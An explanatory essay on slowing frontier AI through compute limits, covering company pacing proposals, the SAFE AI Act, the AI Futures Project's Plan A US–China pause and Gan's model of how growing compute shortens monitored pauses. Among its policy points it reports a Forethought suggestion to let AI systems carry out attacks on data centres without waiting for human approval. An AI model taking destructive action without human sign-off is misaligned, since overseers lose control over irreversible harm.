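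A limit on ability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's ability and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text. Chips would then move from one kind of training to another. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the companies are sharing data but still disagree on how to measure progress and when to slow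 down.

Scher and colleagues would object that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a developer might discover that a model had passed the limit only once it existed. Altman's supporters could reply that small steps reduce this risk, because each model would be only slightly stronger than one that developers had already tested. A cap on operations is easier to check in advance but is a less precise measure of danger.

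Anthropic is delaying some training on its own. Amodei has now said it will begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Nvidia equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion, so if that is written off over five years, leaving all of it idle for six weeks would waste roughly $800 million. Anthropic can avoid most of such a loss by using its chips for other work.

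Amodei opposes a longer pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He would support a verifiable global pause that included China, but he thinks the chances are "very low", especially for a lasting one, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Scher and colleagues also want China included from the start. In 2025 they estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

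Amodei thinks a slowdown is more realistic. Under his approach, democracies would regulate the pace of their own developers and slow China by limiting chip exports, improving security and acting against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Existing American data centres and TSMC's fabs could keep running. But export limits also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and any later pause would have to restrain the fabs they built to supply it. The MIRI draft would instead use chips to reward countries that accept inspection. Amodei could answer that China has not offered to accept inspection, and that a longer lead gives democracies more time to be careful.

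### The SAFE AI Act

Governments could also require restraint by law, which would avoid the antitrust risk of an agreement among companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the federal government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

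Like OpenAI's plan, the bill would leave existing chips in use. A limit on growth would mainly affect companies building ahead of demand, since they would have to wait longer for the stronger models whose revenue was meant to pay for new data centres. American companies would object that foreign rivals could continue without a limit. Supporters could reply that Congress can act without a treaty, and that having evaluators already inside American companies would make a later agreement easier for other countries to check.

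Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed stock would be nearly four times its present size by then. Developers would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the limit began, much as Chinese companies rushed to order H20 chips before the American restriction.

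## A modelled US–China pause in which computing power keeps growing

The MIRI draft would cap training and might also limit chip production. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would let the United States and China keep adding chips, even during five years in which nobody trains a stronger model. The project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since modelled how long such a pause could last while each side's compute grows.

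### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029. They would license the buyers of new chips and, as in the MIRI draft, have inspectors track the chips from the factory. Inspectors would also search for chips already in use, partly through sales records. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of these, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers. Owners would then move their chips into audited data centres with monitoring equipment that would take engineers one or two years to develop.

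Companies could continue training there, under a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise together. They would have to publish their research, which would let dozens of companies around the world catch up. In 2035 the two countries would pause with AIs at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to research how to control stronger ones. They would restart in 2040.

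The project calls its penalty for cheating mutually assured compute destruction. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it would work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

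The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, but Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed one of the plan's authors for a podcast, report that the team gives it only a 5–20 per cent chance of happening. The team does not want the pause to last for many decades, partly because such agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. A country could also run a secret programme on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed. The project calculates that such a programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and puts the programme's chance of winning below 10 per cent. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret programme failed.

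Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has much more detail on tracking and destroying chips than on how the governments would make decisions together. OPEC's disputes over baselines suggest this gap is serious, because the two governments would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

### How quickly a secret programme would catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both stopped making their AI more capable. One, the follower, is six months behind and may secretly start again. The agreement can last only if the leader has enough time to find out and respond.

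Compute doubles every six months in Gan's example, pause or no pause. If K₀ is the amount at the start and t is the number of months since then, compute is

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6).

Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of AI development, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every science. Research at level 1 goes ten times as fast as at level 0 with the same compute. At full speed, a developer takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

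Let F be the leader's capability and B the follower's. With Gan's fitted numbers, the follower's progress per month is

dB/dt = 0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + 0.106 × (F − B).

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute and models improve. The second is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and drops to zero if the follower overtakes the leader.

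At the start, the leader (F) is at 0 and the follower (B) is at −0.058, where the leader was six months earlier. The follower gains about 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062, or 81 per cent of its progress, from diffusion. If the leader then stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, and needs 12 months to cover the six-month gap. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and chose his coefficients to reproduce them, so the figure is an assumption of the model. Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up in half that time during an American pause.

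If both countries pause, F and B stay fixed but compute keeps growing. After a year, the follower's own research would run twice as fast as at the start, and a secret programme would catch up in 8.61 months. After two years, it would run four times as fast and need only 5.74 months. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart, so it shrinks even though neither country's AI has improved.

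### Monitoring that deters cheating at an acceptable price

Gan gives each country the same four invented payoffs. The table shows what a country gets, depending on what it and the other country do.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the model, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country in a successful pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and one that breaks out unopposed gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

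Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With inspections, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because restarting gives the country that discovered the breakout 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it only 0.6.

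Cheating is therefore a gamble. It does not pay if the chance of discovery in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32.

This is the same fraction as in the compliance condition for cartels, (D − C)/(D − P), with the chance of discovery in place of the discount factor.

Suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of doing so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 0.32 when

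m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring also has to leave both countries no worse off than a race would. In Gan's example, it lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race before that deduction, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring at that level deters cheating only if the window w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

### When the agreement stops working

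| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's model of a 36-month pause, the window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then the pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country will sign.

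A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breakout, the limit moves to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. OpenAI stopped its frontier training for 11 days in 2026 while it repaired its safeguards. Before restarting, a government would also have to decide whether the evidence justified ending a treaty.

Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and checking that they do, would make the pause safer and so more valuable. Gan finds that the agreement could then last until month 25.5.

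The monitoring in this model deters cheating but does not reliably catch it. At the start of the pause, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed. A government would need to set m at 0.19 to hold that share to 10 per cent. This would cost 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from the agreement. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would accept, a breakout at the start would have about an even chance of success. Military planners who prepare for what a rival could do, whatever its incentives, would probably find that unacceptable.

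### How far to trust the date

Gan's date depends largely on numbers he chose. He says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and those values, with the cost of monitoring, set the 6.89 months. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the limit would come earlier, at month 10.8. The limit is less sensitive to the speed of AI progress, moving only to month 19.1 if a developer takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from level 0 to level 1.

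The payoffs also understate the danger in Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause has a 2.3 per cent chance. With those figures, a country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

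Similar rivals would have even less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader, relying only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. That is too short for any agreement at the basic monitoring cost. If the countries are equal in both compute and capability, a secret programme takes the lead at once, so an agreement is possible only if the cheating country needs a long lead to do real harm. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but cannot start if six months' worth is enough. This matters for Plan A because companies would publish their research, so the countries would probably enter the 2035 pause with similar AI.

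It is also unclear what the leader would lose by being overtaken. In the simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach level 1 first after a scheduled restart at month 36. The breakout would therefore be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

Gan also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the military secrets that inspections might expose. Repeated dealings between the two countries could make cooperation easier than in his model, but a few false alarms could make it much harder.

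### If compute grows more slowly

Compute growth has one of the largest effects on the date. Gan finds that if compute doubled every three months, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Six months is a fast doubling time, since Epoch AI estimates that world sales of AI computing power currently double about every nine months. The first row of the next table is Gan's example. The other rows are rough recalculations, not his results, that use his equations and fitted numbers with other growth rates. The last column gives the time a developer restarting after a 36-month pause would take to get from level 0 to level 1.

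| Compute during the pause | Window at the start (months) | Window after two years | Window reaches 6.89 months | Level 0 to 1 after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 12 | 5.7 | Month 18.9 | 3.6 months |
| Doubles every 9 months | 13 | 8 | About month 30 | 7 months |
| Doubles every 18 months | 14 | 11 | About month 65 | 14 months |
| Chips arrive at a constant rate | 14 | 11 | Never | 16 months |
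| No new chips | 15 | 15 | Never | 32 months |

If compute doubles every nine months during a 36-month pause, a breakout begun from about month 29 onward could not succeed before the scheduled restart. In this version, the follower needs almost 13 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Choosing new coefficients to bring the catch-up time back to 12 months, as Gan seems to do when he varies the growth rate, moves the limit from month 30 to about month 27.

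If chip production stopped and every chip already made had arrived, the follower's research would no longer speed up, and its catch-up time would stay the same for as long as the pause lasted. If compute had been doubling every six months, growth would have to end by about month 23 to keep the window above 6.89 months. If growth ended at month 12, the window would stay at about 10 months.

If chip deliveries stayed at the present rate, which is roughly what existing contracts imply, the window would shorten much less than if they grew. If chips last five years, the stock could reach only about four times its present size at that rate, and the window would level off at around 10 months. An agreement would therefore gain most of the benefit of a freeze by stopping the growth of chip output, without closing a fab.

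In the equation, catch-up time depends only on the follower's compute. If American and Taiwanese companies stopped making AI chips while Chinese fabs expanded, the leader's window would keep shrinking. The leader's compute affects the follower's window in the same way, so each government would want the limit to cover the other's fabs.

By the 2030s, growth may have slowed even without an agreement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, because the supply of lithography machines is limited. At that rate, the stock would double about every three years. The AI Futures Project expects faster growth at first, about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. In the middle of that range, compute would double every 18 months and grow about tenfold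 during the five-year pause. It would reach the limit at month 65 (see table), five months after the planned restart. At the upper end, it would reach the limit at about month 42.

These figures assume that one country enters the pause six months behind. If the rivals start level, Gan's formula puts the limit at about month 31 with computing power still doubling every 18 months, even if a country that cheats needs 12 months' worth of progress to do real harm. Plan A would then need cheaper monitoring or a heavier penalty to last through the second half of its pause.

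### The dispute over hardware overhang

A shrinking window makes a pause harder to maintain, and the extra chips could make its end more dangerous. In Gan's example, compute grows 64-fold over 36 months. Developers who restart together would make as much progress in 3.6 months as they would have made in 18 months at the pre-pause pace, leaving little time to notice and correct a problem.

Forethought makes this its main objection to Plan A. On the project's own figures, compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also use all the published algorithms that the two governments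 had banned, and more countries and companies would have enough compute to try.

Gan's square-root rule makes research only 3.2 times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with five times in the project's estimate. Using the project's figure moves Gan's limit with 18-month doubling from about month 65 to about month 45, well before Plan A's restart.

How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without the pause. Forethought concedes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the pause might create a new danger.

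Gan's results are a partial reply, because longer pauses reduce the danger in his simulations even though compute keeps growing. A race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after a mutual pause of 12 months and 7 per cent after 24. But in his formula, a faster jump is more dangerous only because it leaves less time for safety research, so his simulations leave out the possibility that speed itself overwhelms the people in charge. The results also assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches level 1. If the other country carries on, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

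Defenders of Plan A have other reasons to want more chips. With enough compute, developers can improve AI by building larger models that reason in readable text, and would have less need for new designs whose reasoning people cannot follow. Forethought agrees that this is probably safer. Growing legal compute would also make any hidden cluster relatively smaller. If a country hid 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and the declared stock then grew tenfold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.15 per cent.

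Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to prevent a sudden jump. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that a country caught cheating lost its data centres and ended up with 0 instead of 1.0. A 22 per cent chance of discovery would then be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement could last until about month 31 even with compute doubling every six months. But if the other country destroyed the cheat's data centres, it would lose its own too. It would carry out the threat only if it preferred that outcome to racing, which brings it 1.0. A government that had just lost most of its computing industry might well be worse off than that.

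Forethought therefore doubts that either government would carry out the threat. An attack would also have to destroy fabs and automated factories, or the cheating side could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the attack without waiting for human approval, which would make the threat more believable but could turn a false alarm into an economic disaster.

Its preferred alternative is to ban new data centres and fabs first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more chips if needed, but they would struggle to get rid of existing data centres and fabs because owners with sunk costs would want to keep them running. This is a strong argument for limiting construction early. The main drawback is that better software can leak to secret projects, while a chip can be in only one place.

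### Whether weaker demand would slow chipmaking

The overhang might be smaller than these figures suggest if a pause reduced demand for chips. AI developers are among Nvidia's largest customers. If they could not train larger models, Nvidia might order fewer wafers and spend less on new designs, and its suppliers might build fewer fabs. People who take this view say the usual overhang argument relies on a wrong assumption that chip progress doesn't depend on the companies that pay for it.

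Others reply that people would still want more compute to run existing models, and that chipmakers have other customers. They also attribute past shortages to the time it takes to build factories and to Nvidia's market power, which let it sell fewer chips at higher prices. If competition later lowered prices, buyers could afford more chips than before the pause.

The state of the supply chain at the end of 2026 supports one side for a short pause and the other for a long one. Nvidia could halve its prices and still make a profit, and the fabs TSMC is already building would add supply until about 2029. Weaker demand would therefore do little to reduce the overhang from a pause of one or two years that began now. In a longer pause, owners would not start the next generation of fabs, and growth in computing power would slow. Demand would do less to limit that growth in Plan A, where governments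 want millions of expert-level AIs at work throughout the pause and the economy is growing extremely fast.

### What a halt in compute growth would achieve alone

If governments stopped chip output from growing but left AI research unrestricted, AI progress would slow but continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated the size of the slowdown using their own model of AI development. In their standard forecast, AI automates the engineering work of AI development in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later.

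| When compute for training and experiments stops growing | AI automates AI engineering | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A halt at the start of 2027 lengthens the wait for automated engineering from three years to 12. A halt two years later less than doubles the wait, because it prevents future growth but leaves developers with the chips they already have, which by 2029 would provide enough compute to get most of the way.

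The forecasters explain the result by estimating how much experimental compute and human labour each contribute to research. Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year, and they expect that to slow to twofold by 2030. They estimate that ten times as much compute makes research 2.5 times as productive. Growth in compute therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 each year, while growth in the workforce adds a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from compute. If compute stops growing, software improvements gradually slow, averaging about half their usual pace over the first 12 years. Developers also lose the gains from ever larger training runs, which reduces overall progress to about a quarter of its usual pace.

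These forecasts come from a model with many uncertain inputs and leave out AI's own contribution to designing better chips. Other estimates vary widely. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario guessed that severe limits on the supply of compute could add a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. A sceptic who thinks the chips already installed are enough for superhuman AI expected that ending chip production would make the wait for it only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

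Much of the disagreement is about how much progress in algorithms depends on large experiments. If researchers can make most of their discoveries on a few chips, a freeze on hardware will not slow them much. An earlier study by Barnett, which Scher cites, suggests that about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been discovered this way. A freeze could also take effect later than the forecasters assumed, because chips already being made would keep arriving for about half a year.
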